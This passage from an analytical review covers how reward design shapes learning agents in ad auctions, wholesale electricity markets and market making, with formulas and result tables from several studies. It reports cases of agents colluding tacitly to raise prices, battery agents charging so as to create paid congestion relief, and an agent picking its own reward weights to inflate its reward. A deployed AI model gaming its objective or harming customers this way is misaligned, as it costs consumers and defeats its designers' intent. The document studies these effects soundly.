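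Sharing by bid gives B's agent the largest reward when it loses narrowly. A still gets the slot, so total value is as high as possible, but A pays 2.75 for it instead of nothing. A's agent also gets a larger share by bidding more. In a single auction, both bids would therefore rise towards the maximum, and only the limited budget restrains them.

Wen and colleagues work out when the agent with the lower value will give way. If B's agent matches A's bid and A wins the tie, B's agent gets half of A's value. If it outbids A, the most it can get is its own value times the share for bidding the maximum against the minimum. It therefore gives way, whatever A bids, if

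$$\frac{v_A}{v_B} \ge \frac{2}{1 + e^{-(b_{\max} - b_{\min})/\tau}}$$

For bids from 0 to 5, the right-hand side is 1.85 at a temperature of 2 and 1.55 at a temperature of 4, and it approaches 1 as the temperature rises. A higher temperature thus makes agents give way over smaller differences in value. (Wen and colleagues state the result as a minimum temperature. The fraction in their printed theorem is upside down, but their proof leads to the condition above.)

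Wen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulator built from six hours of Taobao's search auctions on 18 November 2020. Alibaba has millions of advertisers, too many to train an agent for each, so they used three agents, one each for advertisers who wanted clicks, purchases, or products added to shoppers' baskets. Each agent chose an average bid for its group, and the software raised or lowered it for each advertiser depending on how valuable the slot was to them.

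With unequal budgets, the platform's revenue was 79.3 with individual rewards, 74.8 at a temperature of 2 and 57.5 with the joint reward. Total value was 99.6, 101.2 and about 102, respectively. A temperature of 2 therefore achieved most of the joint reward's gain in total value with about a fifth of its loss in revenue. Total value was highest at a temperature of 4, at 103.1, but such small differences are uncertain with three runs per setting.

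### Bidding bars

At higher temperatures, a bid has less effect on an agent's share, and the agents start bidding low again. Wen and colleagues countered this by setting a bar for each agent's bids during training. An agent that bids below its bar gets no reward for that slot, even if it wins.

A fixed bar is hard to choose, so they trained a second agent for each bidder to set the bar slot by slot. The two agents receive the rewards

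$$r_i^{\text{bidder}} = z_i\, r_i \qquad\qquad r_i^{\text{bar}} = z_i\, p$$

where r is the share from the softmax formula, p is the price that the winner pays, and z is 1 if the bid reaches the bar and 0 if it doesn't. If the bar agent were rewarded with the price alone, it would lose nothing by setting impossibly high bars. With z in its reward, it gets nothing when the bidder falls short, so it learns to set the highest bar that the bidder will still clear. In an episode that Wen and colleagues plotted, the bars stayed just under the bids and rose and fell with them.

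The comparison used a larger total budget because low bidding costs the platform more when advertisers have money left over. The ± figures are standard deviations over runs.

| Training | Total value | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by bid, no bars | 104.0 ± 3.3 | 99.6 ± 18.2 |
| Fixed bar of 1 | 104.5 ± 1.4 | 114.3 ± 17.1 |
| Fixed bar of 4 | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 164.9 ± 1.3 |
| Learned bars | 103.9 ± 1.2 | 134.6 ± 8.2 |

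The learned bars raised revenue by about a third with no clear effect on total value. A fixed bar of 4 would have raised revenue by another 30 points but lowered total value by about 5 points, so a platform that cared only about revenue would have chosen it.

The bars are used only during training. Afterward, the auction has no minimum bid and its rules are the same as before, but the advertiser's own agent still bids as it learned to when winning a slot too cheaply was worth nothing. The effect resembles that of a reserve price, the lowest price at which a seller will sell, except that a reserve price is part of the auction and an advertiser can ask what it is.

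### The live test

The complete system combined sharing by bid with learned bars. In the simulator, with equal budgets for the three groups, it compared with the alternatives as follows:

| Bidding | Total value | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers' manual bids | 64.5 | 16.9 |
| Individual rewards | 104.1 ± 0.8 | 86.8 ± 1.2 |
| Joint reward | 104.3 ± 2.3 | 66.9 ± 10.2 |
| Shared by bid, with learned bars | 105.3 ± 1.3 | 80.6 ± 3.2 |

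The three learning systems differ by at most 1.2 points of total value, no more than runs of the same system vary, so the case for giving up individual rewards is weak when budgets are equal. When one group had three times the budget of another, the complete system's advantage over individual rewards grew to 3.8 points, but its revenue was 19% lower.

Alibaba then tried the system on 1% of Taobao's display advertising traffic from 30 January to 3 February 2021. Total value was 4.6% higher than with individual rewards, with all three groups gaining between 4% and 5%, while revenue was 3.9% lower. Wen and colleagues give no margin of error for these five days, but both changes were in the same direction as in the simulations.

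### Whose interest the reward serves

In the live test, advertisers got about 9% more value for each yuan they spent, and Alibaba earned 4% less. Wen and colleagues argue that the platform's long-term health depends on advertisers doing well. Alibaba would break even if advertisers spent about 4% more in response, but a five-day test is too short to show whether they would.

Total value is itself a proxy. Wen and colleagues divide the value each group won by the value it could have won by taking every slot, then add the three percentages. This counts one percent of the available clicks as much as one percent of the available purchases, although few merchants would exchange them at that rate. Some members of a group can also lose value even when the group gains on average. An advertiser can influence its agent's reward only through the goal and budget it enters, and it may do better by misreporting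 them.

As a central designer, Alibaba has an advantage over separate owners because it can give every agent the same reward. In the two-seller price game, an owner whose agent gave weight to the rival's profit lost out if the rival's agent didn't do the same. With a shared reward, no advertiser in the system loses out this way. But merchants who still bid by hand are outside the arrangement, so they may benefit when an agent holds back.

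Guan, Wu and colleagues included those merchants and the platform explicitly. Their stated problem has a minimum result for each advertiser that uses the software, and requires total payments to be at least a set fraction of total sales. They trained the system on a score for the whole market:

$$M = \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{sales}_0} - 1 - \left|\frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{revenue}_0} - 1\right|$$

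Sales include those of merchants who bid by hand, and revenue is what the platform collects. The zeros mark the results of Alibaba's existing bidding software. A 6% rise in sales scores 0.06 if revenue stays the same, but only 0.02 if revenue falls or rises by 4%. The score thus protects the platform from low bids and advertisers from higher costs. In the MAAB live test, total value rose by 4.6% and revenue fell by 3.9%, which would score 0.007 if total value is treated as sales.

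They added 1.2 times the score of the worst-performing group of advertisers to this score. A reward like this would discourage the treatment that group 2 received in the display simulation. But because training scored whole groups, an individual advertiser could still fall below its promised minimum.

Guan, Wu and colleagues also avoided the credit-assignment problem by not giving agents a reward for each slot. They made random changes to the system's 180 parameters, simulated a whole day of auctions with each version, and kept the versions with the best scores. From 12 to 26 September 2020, they ran the resulting system on 20% of the traffic in Taobao's search auctions. Its market-wide score was on average 4.4% better than the existing software's.

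Shoppers' interests enter these rewards only when they click or buy. Low bids may still help shoppers, since sellers who save on advertising may charge less. Zhao and Berman find that prices can fall even when two sellers openly collude on both bids and prices, if enough shoppers consider only the first result. A seller whose agent must spend a fixed budget may have no savings to pass on, because the agent buys more slots when they are cheaper.

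### Price floors and similar agents

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, also sells advertising slots and bids for them on advertisers' behalf. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such platforms in which 48 simulated advertisers bid against each other. Each advertiser's agent is rewarded for the value of the conversions it brings in (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants), and it must keep to a budget and a target cost per conversion. Most of the agents learn from logs of past bidding before they compete in the simulated auctions.

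Although the benchmark has no joint reward, Yang and colleagues expected agents to drive prices down together, especially when conversions are rare. They therefore set a floor price at 80% of the slot's lowest winning price in the historical data. If the winning bid is below the floor, the slot goes unsold. This protects the platform's revenue through the auction itself, whereas Wen and colleagues protected it through the agents' rewards.

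One result looked like collusion despite the floor. Half of the advertisers used a Decision Transformer, a neural network that predicts the next bid from a record of earlier bids and results. The other half used a close variant trained towards a slightly different target. The variant scored 43.9, well ahead of the 36.0 for BidFlow, the method that Yang and colleagues had developed, and paid only 63% of its target cost per conversion. They suspected that the two similar kinds of agent had settled on low prices together, so they raised the floor. These are the average scores of all 48 advertisers when conversions are rare:

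| Floor price | Half Decision Transformer, half variant | Half Decision Transformer, half BidFlow | All variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36.3 | 26.5 | 26.6 |
| 85% | 20.1 | 24.4 | 25.8 |
| 90% | 20.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |

The sharp drop in the first column fits their explanation, because a higher floor hurts agents that rely on low prices. The last column fits less well. If similar agents settle on low prices together, 48 identical agents should do so most of all, yet raising the floor barely affected them. Yang and colleagues also cite the MAAB study as a case of similar agents learning to bid low, but in that study's two-bidder experiment, the agents had the same design under both rewards, and the joint reward brought bids down. It remains unclear whether similar software alone can suppress prices.

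The table also suggests that a small change in the floor can change which bidding method looks best. At 80% the variant wins easily, and at 85% BidFlow does. If a platform used such a benchmark to choose its software, its choice would depend partly on the floor.

In a 13-day live test on Kuaishou that gave each method a third of the traffic, BidFlow raised the platform's revenue by 0.3% and its measure of conversions by 0.7% compared with a heavily tuned Decision Transformer. These gains are much smaller than those in Alibaba's live tests, but here both advertisers and the platform benefited.

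### Coalitions of advertisers

Advertisers can also get the benefits of a joint reward without training agents on one. An agency may bid for many clients, or a large retailer for many of its own products. In *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple rule for such a coalition. In each second-price auction, the member that values the slot most bids, and all the others bid zero. Wen and colleagues' agents learned much the same behaviour from the joint reward.

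Each member tries to get as much value as possible while averaging at least one yuan of value per yuan spent over the whole run. Agents with this goal usually bid more than a slot is worth, because the surplus from cheap slots can pay for expensive ones. In the algorithms that Guan, Zhang and colleagues study, each agent bids its value plus a markup, which it raises after a gain and lowers after a loss. When the members bid separately, they use their markups to compete with each other.

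With these algorithms, the rule gives the coalition at least as much total value as separate bidding in the long run. Whether every member also gets more value for its money depends on the competition. Let v₁ and v₂ be the highest and second-highest values in the coalition, and d the best bid from outside. For members whose values come from the same distribution, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(v_2 - d,\, 0)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\max(d - v_1,\, 0)\right]$$

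The left side measures how much the coalition saves when its second-best member stops pushing up the price. The right side accounts for the risk that the remaining bidder, facing less competition, pays too much to beat an outsider. If the coalition has four members and all values and outside bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left side exceeds the right by 1/6, so each member gains at least 1/24 per auction on average. If the condition fails, some overbidding algorithms would leave the members worse off than if they bid separately.

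Guan, Zhang and colleagues report the coalition's value and its surplus, the value minus what it paid. Subtracting one from the other gives the payments:

| Simulation | Value per auction, separate → coordinated | Paid per auction, separate → coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, invented values | 0.643 → 0.666 | 0.654 → 0.446 |
| Four members, invented values | 0.774 → 0.800 | 0.851 → 0.498 |
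| Four members, values drawn from real prices | 0.620 → 0.928 | 0.660 → 0.773 |

In the simulations with invented values, the coalition won only slightly more value but paid a third to two fifths less, so most of its gain came from lower prices. In the last row, it paid more and won about 50% more value, probably by taking slots from the outside bidders. That increase depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The data contain only winning prices, so the researchers drew each member's values at random from those prices and multiplied the outside bids by a random factor between 1 and 2.

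When members differ in how much they typically value a slot, the coalition as a whole still gains under slightly stronger conditions, but some members may lose. Guan, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the members could share the surplus. An agency's clients would have to agree on how to divide it, but a retailer bidding for its own products would need no such agreement.

The analysis covers the coalition's interests but not the platform's. The outside bid in the model can also represent a reserve price, which limits how much a coalition can save. If every advertiser in an auction belonged to the coalition, only the reserve price would set the price.

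## Power generators bidding in a wholesale electricity market

Unlike advertisers' agents, which buy in auctions, power stations sell through them and gain when prices rise. Most customers use the same amount of electricity whatever it costs that hour, which gives power stations an unusual advantage.

In a day-ahead market, generators submit bids for the following day. Each bid states an amount of electricity and the lowest price the generator will accept for it. For each hour, the market operator accepts bids from cheapest to most expensive until they cover demand. The last accepted bid sets the price, and every generator with an accepted bid receives that price, even if its own bid was much lower.

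Suppose customers need 70 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour, and three plants can each supply up to 40 MWh. Producing one MWh costs £10 at the nuclear plant, £50 at the gas plant and £60 at the coal plant.

| What the plants do | Bids (nuclear, gas, coal) | Price | Profits (nuclear, gas, coal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bid their cost | £10, £50, £60 | £50 | £1,600, £0, £0 |
| Nuclear alone doubles its bid | £20, £50, £60 | £50 | £1,600, £0, £0 |
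| Gas alone bids just below coal | £10, £59, £60 | £59 | £1,960, £270, £0 |
| All bid 1.5 times cost | £15, £75, £90 | £75 | £2,600, £750, £0 |
| Gas alone goes from 1.5 to 2 times cost | £15, £100, £90 | £90 | £3,200, £0, £900 |
| All bid twice their cost | £20, £100, £120 | £100 | £3,600, £1,500, £0 |

When the gas plant raises its bid from £50 to £59, customers pay £630 more. The nuclear plant gets £360 of that without changing its bid. It can't raise the price itself by bidding slightly more, because the operator always needs more than the 40 MWh the plant can supply.

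With p for the price, q for the plant's output and C for the cost of producing it, the own-profit reward for one hour is

$$r_i = p\,q_i - C_i(q_i)$$

The bid doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the reward only by changing the price or the plant's output.

Power lines in real grids have limited capacity. When a line is full, the operator has to use a more expensive plant on the far side of it, so prices differ from place to place, and each generator receives its local price.

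### Sixty-six generators on a model of the British grid

Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *PowerMarketJax*, trained agents for 66 nuclear, coal and gas units on a simplified British grid. The operator clears all 24 hours of the next day together, and each agent's reward is its unit's profit for the day:

$$r_i = \sum_{t=1}^{24}\left[p_{i,t}\,q_{i,t} - C_i(q_{i,t}) - N_i u_{i,t} - S_i v_{i,t}\right]$$

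Here u is 1 in every hour the unit is on, and N is the fixed hourly cost of keeping it on. v is 1 in an hour when the unit starts up, and the agent then also pays the start-up cost S. Power cuts do not reduce the reward, but the software reports unmet demand separately, and the user can add a penalty for it.

Once a day, each agent picks a number between 1 and 2 and bids that multiple of its cost. It sees the state of its own unit and a demand forecast, but not past prices or rival bids. Pan and colleagues used 329 days of British demand for training and 36 for testing. They tried both proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, first with one network shared by all the generators and then with a separate network for each generator. Even with a shared network, each agent maximised only its own profit.

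All four versions ended with average bids near 1.5 times cost. With proximal policy optimisation, when the agents shared a network, test prices were 1.50 times their level under truthful bidding and total generator profit over the 36 days rose by £643 million. Without a shared network, the figures were 1.56 times and £917 million. Production costs changed by less than 1%, so nearly all of the extra profit came from customers.

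Pan and colleagues then set the bids by hand. When all 66 generators bid the same multiple of cost, total profit reached the learned level near 1.5 and rose to £697 million at 2. That figure is probably the gain over the learned level, since going from 1 to 1.5 had already added about £643 million. But when they changed one generator's multiple and left the others at their learned bids, profit peaked at multiples of about 1.5 to 1.7 and never exceeded the learned level. Similarly, the gas plant in the example earns £750 when everyone bids 1.5 times cost and £1,500 when everyone bids twice cost, but nothing if it alone raises its bid to twice cost.

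Pan and colleagues give two reasons why the agents miss the joint gain. One is that the gain doesn't show up in any single agent's reward. The 14 nuclear units are among the 16 cheapest, and in almost every hour the country needs more than the 19.2 gigawatts those 16 can supply. A nuclear unit that raises its bid alone therefore sees almost no change in price, although higher bids from everyone would earn it a lot of money.

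The other reason is that agents exploring separately almost never try high bids at the same time. If each of the 66 agents had an even chance of bidding above 1.5 on a given day, all of them would do so together about once in 74 billion billion days.

The figure of 1.5 may reflect the market less than it seems to, because it is the midpoint of the allowed range and untrained agents start near there. On a standard test grid where bids were capped at 1.4 times cost, the two versions tested ended at averages of 1.19 and 1.21, also close to the midpoint. Training did have some effect on that grid, as profits fell when the units that set the price learned to bid closer to cost. On the British grid, bids from the shared-network version of proximal policy optimisation rose to about 1.7 before returning to 1.5, which suggests that something besides the starting point held them there. Raising the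 British limit to 3 would be a simple check. If the agents then settled near 2, the midpoint would be the better explanation.

The same study also covers a real-time market, which adjusts output every half-hour on the day itself. In this market, 36 of the 66 units never run, so their bids have no effect. With separate networks and proximal policy optimisation, these units' average multiple stayed near its starting value, moving from 1.48 to 1.49. With a shared network it fell from 1.52 to 1.03, because the units that did run were learning to bid lower. Pan and colleagues warn against interpreting either number as a strategy.

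### Market power and tacit collusion

A generator has market power if it can profitably raise prices above the competitive level on its own. The gas plant has market power when it bids £59, and it would make the same bid even if it never faced its rivals again.

Tacit collusion depends on how rivals would respond to a lower bid. When all three plants bid 1.5 times cost, the coal plant could bid £74, take the gas plant's place and earn £420. If it doesn't because it expects the gas plant to respond with lower bids the next day, the two are colluding tacitly.

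The British result fits market power better than collusion. The agents see neither past prices nor rival bids, so they have practically no way to detect an undercut and retaliate. In the two-seller experiment by Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, the agents that reached supracompetitive prices could see each other's last price. The British agents also miss a large joint profit that a working cartel would take. But some of the British markup may be due to where the agents started rather than to market power or collusion.

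In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) gave agents the memory they would need to retaliate. Four generators on a small grid were each rewarded for their own profit, and each remembered its own past bids, output and profit, as well as past prices at every location. The generators were not fully independent learners, because during training the neural networks that estimated their future profits could also use joint market information.

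The researchers simulated 18 versions of the market. Markups were modest when power lines had unlimited capacity and much higher when capacity was limited, since once a line is full, a plant on the far side may be the only one able to serve the last customers there. They then chose three of the versions with limited lines and, after training, forced one generator to maximize its immediate profit. In two of them, rivals cut their bids, the generator's profit fell, and bids later recovered. In the third, rivals hardly reacted and the generator kept its gain.

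Next, they retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. The retaliation disappeared, but overall the bids did not fall. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that two of the three cases are consistent with tacit collusion, and that market power from the grid also supported the high prices. Market power probably accounts for most of the markup even in those two cases, since bids stayed high without retaliation. Price cuts after a forced deviation are also weak evidence of punishment, as den Boer and colleagues showed. The researchers picked the cases that looked most suspicious, so finding two out of three consistent with collusion doesn't show how common it would be.

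### Testing market rules before they take effect

By the late 1990s, researchers were using learning generators to evaluate real reforms. At the time, England and Wales traded electricity through a daily auction called the Pool, which paid every accepted generator the same price. The regulator wanted to replace it with direct trading in which generators were paid the prices they bid, and expected prices to fall by around 10%.

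In *A Model-Based Comparison of Pool and Bilateral Market Mechanisms for Electricity Trading*, Bower and Bunn (1999) gave each generating firm an agent with two goals: to sell at least a target share of its capacity and to make more profit than the day before. An agent that missed its sales target cut all its bids by a random percentage. If it met the target but its profit hadn't risen, it moved its bids up or down at random. If it achieved both goals, it repeated its last decision.

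After 750 simulated days, prices were lowest under the existing Pool rules and highest when generators bid separately for each hour and were paid what they bid. Keeping daily bids but paying generators what they bid raised the average nuclear bid from £1.65 to £102.78 per MWh. Under the Pool rules, a nuclear plant could bid almost nothing and still receive the price set by other plants' bids. Under the new rule, it had to guess that price, and when it guessed too high it lost sales to plants with higher costs, which therefore faced less competition.

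The reform went ahead in 2001. Bower and Bunn had warned that its effect on prices would be hard to isolate, because the regulator was also making large generators sell plants.

Before the reform, the regulator, Ofgem, asked large generators to accept a licence condition against market abuse. Two of them, AES and British Energy, refused, and the case went to the Competition Commission. For that inquiry, Bunn and Oliveira (2003) simulated 24 generators and 13 electricity suppliers in *Evaluating individual market power in electricity markets via agent-based simulation*. A generator's reward was its daily profit, minus a penalty if it relied too heavily on the last-minute balancing market.

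Prices ended up above cost even when every generator offered its full capacity. Neither AES nor British Energy made a statistically significant gain by withholding capacity on its own, but both did when they withheld it together. This helped the companies, because the Commission's definition of market power required a firm to profit while acting independently.

Bunn and Oliveira measured these profits over the last 10 of 50 simulated days, when the agents may still have been learning. In longer runs of one scenario, the average price in a busy hour fell from £24.60 on day 50 to £19.80 on day 400, and prices in the peak hour never settled.

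The Commission rejected the licence condition, mainly because it thought the condition was an awkward way to regulate and that competition law was enough. In 2009 Ofgem proposed a broad new condition, which the consultancy NERA opposed in *Market Power in Electricity Markets* (2009).

### What real generators gain from a high price

Real generators often sell much of their output in advance at a fixed price, which changes what they gain from a high bid. If a plant has sold k MWh at a contract price f, its profit is

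$$r_i = p\,q_i - C_i(q_i) + (f - p)\,k_i$$

Suppose the gas plant has sold 30 MWh in advance at £55. It makes £150 whether it bids £50 or £59, because the contract cancels out any change in the market price. If it bids £61, the coal plant replaces it, and the gas plant has to buy 30 MWh at £60 to deliver at £55, losing £150. An agent trained without the contract would learn to bid £59, risking that loss for no extra profit.

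In the Bower and Bunn simulations, sales targets stood in for contracts, and prices fell when the three largest coal and gas generators had higher targets. The results from Pan and colleagues' simulated real-time market are consistent with this. In that market, the day-ahead schedule works like a contract, and only deviations from it are settled at the real-time price. Demand typically differed from the schedule by less than 1%. Average bids among the units that ran fell during training under all four methods, to 1.04 times cost under one method and between 1.24 and 1.40 times cost under the other three.

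Regulators also limit what a generator can gain from high prices. The two largest fossil-fuel generators in England and Wales agreed to keep average Pool prices below £24 per MWh from 1994 to 1996 and to sell some of their plants. A reward based only on a generator's own profit does not account for such agreements.

Leaving out contracts and regulators probably makes simulated prices too high. Bunn and Oliveira add that their agents could practise under unchanging conditions. Real firms face changes in demand, fuel costs and grid limits, which make coordination harder. But simulated agents can miss profits that a human manager would spot, such as the joint gain in the British model. Pan and colleagues therefore say their learned bids are not predictions of how real participants behave.

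Own profit may not be the right starting point when competitors use the same software. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, examined the bids of large batteries in Australia, many of which rely on bidding programs from Tesla or Fluence. He estimated the weight (λ in the general formula) that each battery's bids gave to the profits of other firms' batteries using the same provider. Where the provider controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price, λ was close to 1 during the evening peak. Below 30% he found no such effect. He estimates that this behaviour costs consumers about $5.5 million a year. The software's reward or objective can't be determined from the bids, but a simulation in which every battery maximised its own profit would have missed this behaviour.

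Simulated agents can expose a loophole in the rules even if they are poor models of real firms. Pan and colleagues also simulated a local market in which the grid operator pays battery owners to relieve overloaded lines. The agents kept their prices near the minimum, but they learned to charge their batteries in ways that put more load on the lines, so the operator had to buy more relief. With 24 owners trained on their own profit, the share of periods in which the operator bought relief rose from 5.0% to 18.7%. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers excluded this extra charging from the calculation of how much relief the operator needed.

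## Market makers and traders whose profit is adjusted for risk

A market maker continually offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, so others can trade immediately. It earns the difference between the two prices, called the spread. Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a trader who offers to buy 100 shares at 99.50 and sell 100 at 101.00. If others accept both offers, the trader makes 150.

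Often only buyers or only sellers trade with the market maker. It is then left with unwanted stock, or owes shares it sold without owning them, and it gains or loses money whenever the price moves.

### Why trading profit is a poor reward

The obvious reward is the change in the market maker's wealth, which is its cash plus the value of its stock at the mid-price. The mid-price is halfway between the best buying and selling prices in the market. Suppose an agent offers to buy 100 shares at 5 cents below the mid-price and to sell 100 shares at 5 cents above it. The last two columns of the table show rewards adjusted for risk.

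| What happens | Stock afterwards | Change in wealth | Minus stock penalty | Price gains cut by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 100 at 99.95, mid-price stays at 100.00 | 100 | +5 | +3 | +5 |
| No trade, mid-price rises to 100.30 | 100 | +30 | +28 | +12 |
| No trade, mid-price falls to 100.10 | 100 | −20 | −22 | −20 |
| Sells 100 at 100.15, mid-price stays at 100.10 | 0 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Total | | +20 | +14 | +2 |

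Half of the profit of 20 comes from the spread, and the other half is luck, because the price happened to be 10 cents higher when the agent sold. In the second step, the agent did nothing and received six times as much as it had for its first trade.

The effect of random price moves on the reward averages out over many steps, but slowly. If the price moves 25 cents up or down at random in each step, an agent holding 100 shares gains or loses $25 when its reward would otherwise be about $5. The agent would need about 625 observations of the same action in the same situation to estimate the average reward to within about $1.

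The usual repair is to subtract a penalty for stock:

$$r = \Delta W - \zeta I^2$$

where ΔW is the change in wealth, I is the number of shares held and ζ is a weight that the designer chooses. The table uses a ζ of 0.0002, so 100 shares cost the agent 2 per step and 200 shares cost 8. The agent now has a reason to sell quickly. If asking 3 cents less for its 100 shares cuts the expected wait from four steps to two, it gives up 3 in profit and saves 4 in penalties.

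*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between two similar-looking parts of this reward, the valuation of stock at every step and the penalty. The valuation only changes when the agent receives its reward. If the reward were cash alone, the agent above would get −9,995 for buying and +10,015 for selling, which still adds up to 20 but makes it hard to learn which step helped. The penalty changes the best policy, making profits steadier but lower on average.

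In practice the penalty can also raise profit, because an agent trained on a noisy reward may never find the most profitable policy. When *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared rewards over 150 trading sessions, agents trained with a stock penalty weighted at 0.2 earned the most, and those trained on profit alone did much worse on both wealth and stock control. The best weight also depends on how much risk the owner will accept. *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019) used different penalties to create market makers with different tolerances for risk, and all three penalties reduced the stock held.

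### Cutting only the lucky gains

Spooner and colleagues tried a different repair. They split the change in wealth into what the agent earned from its quotes, s, and what it gained or lost because the price of its stock moved, g. The reward is then

$$r = s + g - \max(0,\ \eta g)$$

With η at 0.6, the agent receives 40% of any gain from a price move but bears all of any loss, as in the last column of the table. A holding that gains or loses 25 with equal chance is worth (10 − 25)/2 = −7.5 per step. The agent should hold stock only if the chance of the price moving its way is above 71%. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one grows as the market becomes more volatile.

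They tested it in a simulator that replayed the 2010 order books of ten European shares. The agent used SARSA, which is like Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the one it estimates to be best. The agent was the only learner, and its orders could not move the market. The figures below are mean daily profits on four of the shares, with standard deviations. They are divided by each share's average spread and given in tens of thousands.

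| Share | Plain profit | Gains and losses both cut by 60% | Only gains cut by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.5 ± 155.3 | −11.8 ± 214.2 | 13.9 ± 10.6 |
| Vodafone | 6.7 ± 37.3 | 8.9 ± 93.1 | 9.6 ± 6.9 |
| Santander | 39.6 ± 255.7 | 27.4 ± 155.9 | 5.8 ± 13.2 |
| ING | −11.0 ± 343.3 | 90.1 ± 446.1 | −6.7 ± 68.8 |

Cutting only the gains in the reward made profits steadier for all ten shares. Average profit rose for five and fell for five, so the main benefit was lower risk. Cutting gains and losses equally didn't make profits steadier, probably because a bet that is profitable on average remains so when its gains and losses shrink equally.

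For HSBC, the agent switched from large one-sided holdings to small balanced ones at an η of only about 0.1. Spooner and colleagues' final agent, which also saw more information about the market, held 104 HSBC shares on average, compared with 2,678 for a simple rule that always quoted at a fixed distance. For UniCredit, it held one share on average and earned almost nothing. Each of its orders was for 1,000 shares, so it must have held stock very rarely. A reward that discourages risk can therefore also lead an agent to trade very little.

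### Own-profit, hostile and mixed market makers

An inventory penalty addresses the agent's own risk. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) kept this penalty and varied how the reward treated a rival.

In their simulation, the mid-price moves at random, and customers arrive in roughly equal numbers to buy and to sell. Each market maker chooses how far from the mid-price to quote, and the closer its quotes, the more of the orders it gets. The first agent, here called the incumbent, trained without rivals on its own profit minus stock penalties. Three newcomers then trained separately against it while its rule stayed fixed. Write r_own for a newcomer's own penalised profit and r_inc for the incumbent's. The newcomers' rewards were

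$$r^{\text{own-profit}} = r_{\text{own}} \qquad r^{\text{hostile}} = -r_{\text{inc}} \qquad r^{\text{mixed}} = \omega\, r_{\text{own}} - (1-\omega)\, r_{\text{inc}} - k(\omega - 0.5)^2$$

Unlike a relative reward, the hostile reward ignores the agent's own profit. The mixed agent chooses the weight ω at every step, and k sets the penalty for moving ω away from 0.5.

| Market makers | Distance from mid-price | Market share | Profit | Average spread |
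|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent alone | 2.48 | 100% | 506 | 4.96 |
| Incumbent, own-profit newcomer | 2.49, 2.13 | 37%, 63% | 193, 275 | 4.62 |
| Incumbent, hostile newcomer | 2.52, 1.48 | 16%, 84% | 81, 261 | 4.01 |
| Incumbent, mixed newcomer | 2.53, 2.10 | 33%, 67% | 172, 285 | 4.63 |
| Two own-profit newcomers | 2.12, 2.12 | 50%, 50% | 219, 223 | 4.24 |
| Own-profit and hostile newcomers | 2.17, 1.48 | 24%, 76% | 105, 234 | 3.65 |
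| Own-profit and mixed newcomers | 2.15, 2.13 | 47%, 53% | 215, 219 | 4.28 |

Against the incumbent, the hostile agent earned 14 less than the own-profit newcomer, a difference within the variation between test runs, and cost the incumbent another 111. The average spread understates the benefit to customers, because most of them traded at the hostile agent's better prices. Weighted by market share, the average distance between customers' trade prices and the mid-price fell 27%, from 2.26 to 1.65.

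The hostile agent's own profit doesn't count toward its reward, so it should quote at the mid-price and take nearly every order. It stopped at 1.48, possibly because its training ended too early.

Wang and colleagues see the mixed agent as the more sustainable design, because it won market share while doing less damage to its rivals. Its weight settled at 0.70 against both opponents, which they interpret as a leaning towards self-interest. The formula offers a simpler explanation. For given profits, the reward is highest when

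$$\omega = 0.5 + \frac{r_{\text{own}} + r_{\text{inc}}}{2k}$$

An agent that chooses its own reward weights will choose the ones that make a high reward easiest to get. As long as the two agents' combined profit is positive, the mixed agent can raise its reward by putting more weight on its own profit, whatever the rival is like. How far it shifts the weight depends on k, which the designers set.

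Wang and colleagues found no evidence of collusion between the incumbent and the own-profit newcomer. They suggest this is because the agents can't influence the mid-price, but market makers can overcharge customers without moving it, by quoting wider spreads. A better explanation is that the agents never learned at the same time and could not see each other's quotes, so they had little chance to learn to cooperate.

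Their spreads were still wide. The market shares in the table imply that an agent's share is proportional to about e^(−1.5d), where d is its distance from the mid-price. Ignoring the stock penalty, the agent's best distance is 1/[1.5 × (1 − its share)]. For two equal agents, this is about 1.3, but the two own-profit newcomers quoted 2.12. Each had learned to respond to an incumbent quoting 2.49, and the best response to that is about 2.0. If the newcomers had then trained against each other, they would probably have narrowed their quotes.

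Other market makers that compete through deep reinforcement learning do learn spreads above the competitive level. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes such a result by Cont and Xiong, who compared the learned spreads with a competitive benchmark. Wang and colleagues mainly checked whether the agents' quotes, trades and losses coincided, which can't show whether a spread is too wide.

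An exchange can also change market makers' rewards by paying them for each share they offer to trade. *Equitable Marketplace Mechanism Design* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2022) simulated a market maker whose reward was its trading profit plus these payments. The exchange was a second learner that set the fees and payments. Its reward combined its own profit with a measure of how equally profits were spread among investors. The fees it learned favoured the group of investors with the most weight in that measure.

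### Market makers that learn to avoid every loss

A market maker faces risk from the stock it holds and from customers who know more than it does. *Q-Learning and Algorithmic Market Making* (Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks, 2025) isolates the second risk by giving the agents a new asset every day, so they never carry stock over.

An asset is worth 98 or 102 with equal probability. One customer arrives each day. There is a 30% chance that the customer knows the value and trades only when it is profitable. A customer who doesn't know the value buys or sells at random. Two Q-learners each choose a selling price and a buying price, with 71 options for each price. The reward is the day's profit, with no penalty for risk. An agent that sells at 101 earns 3 if the asset turns out to be worth 98 and −1 if it is worth 102.

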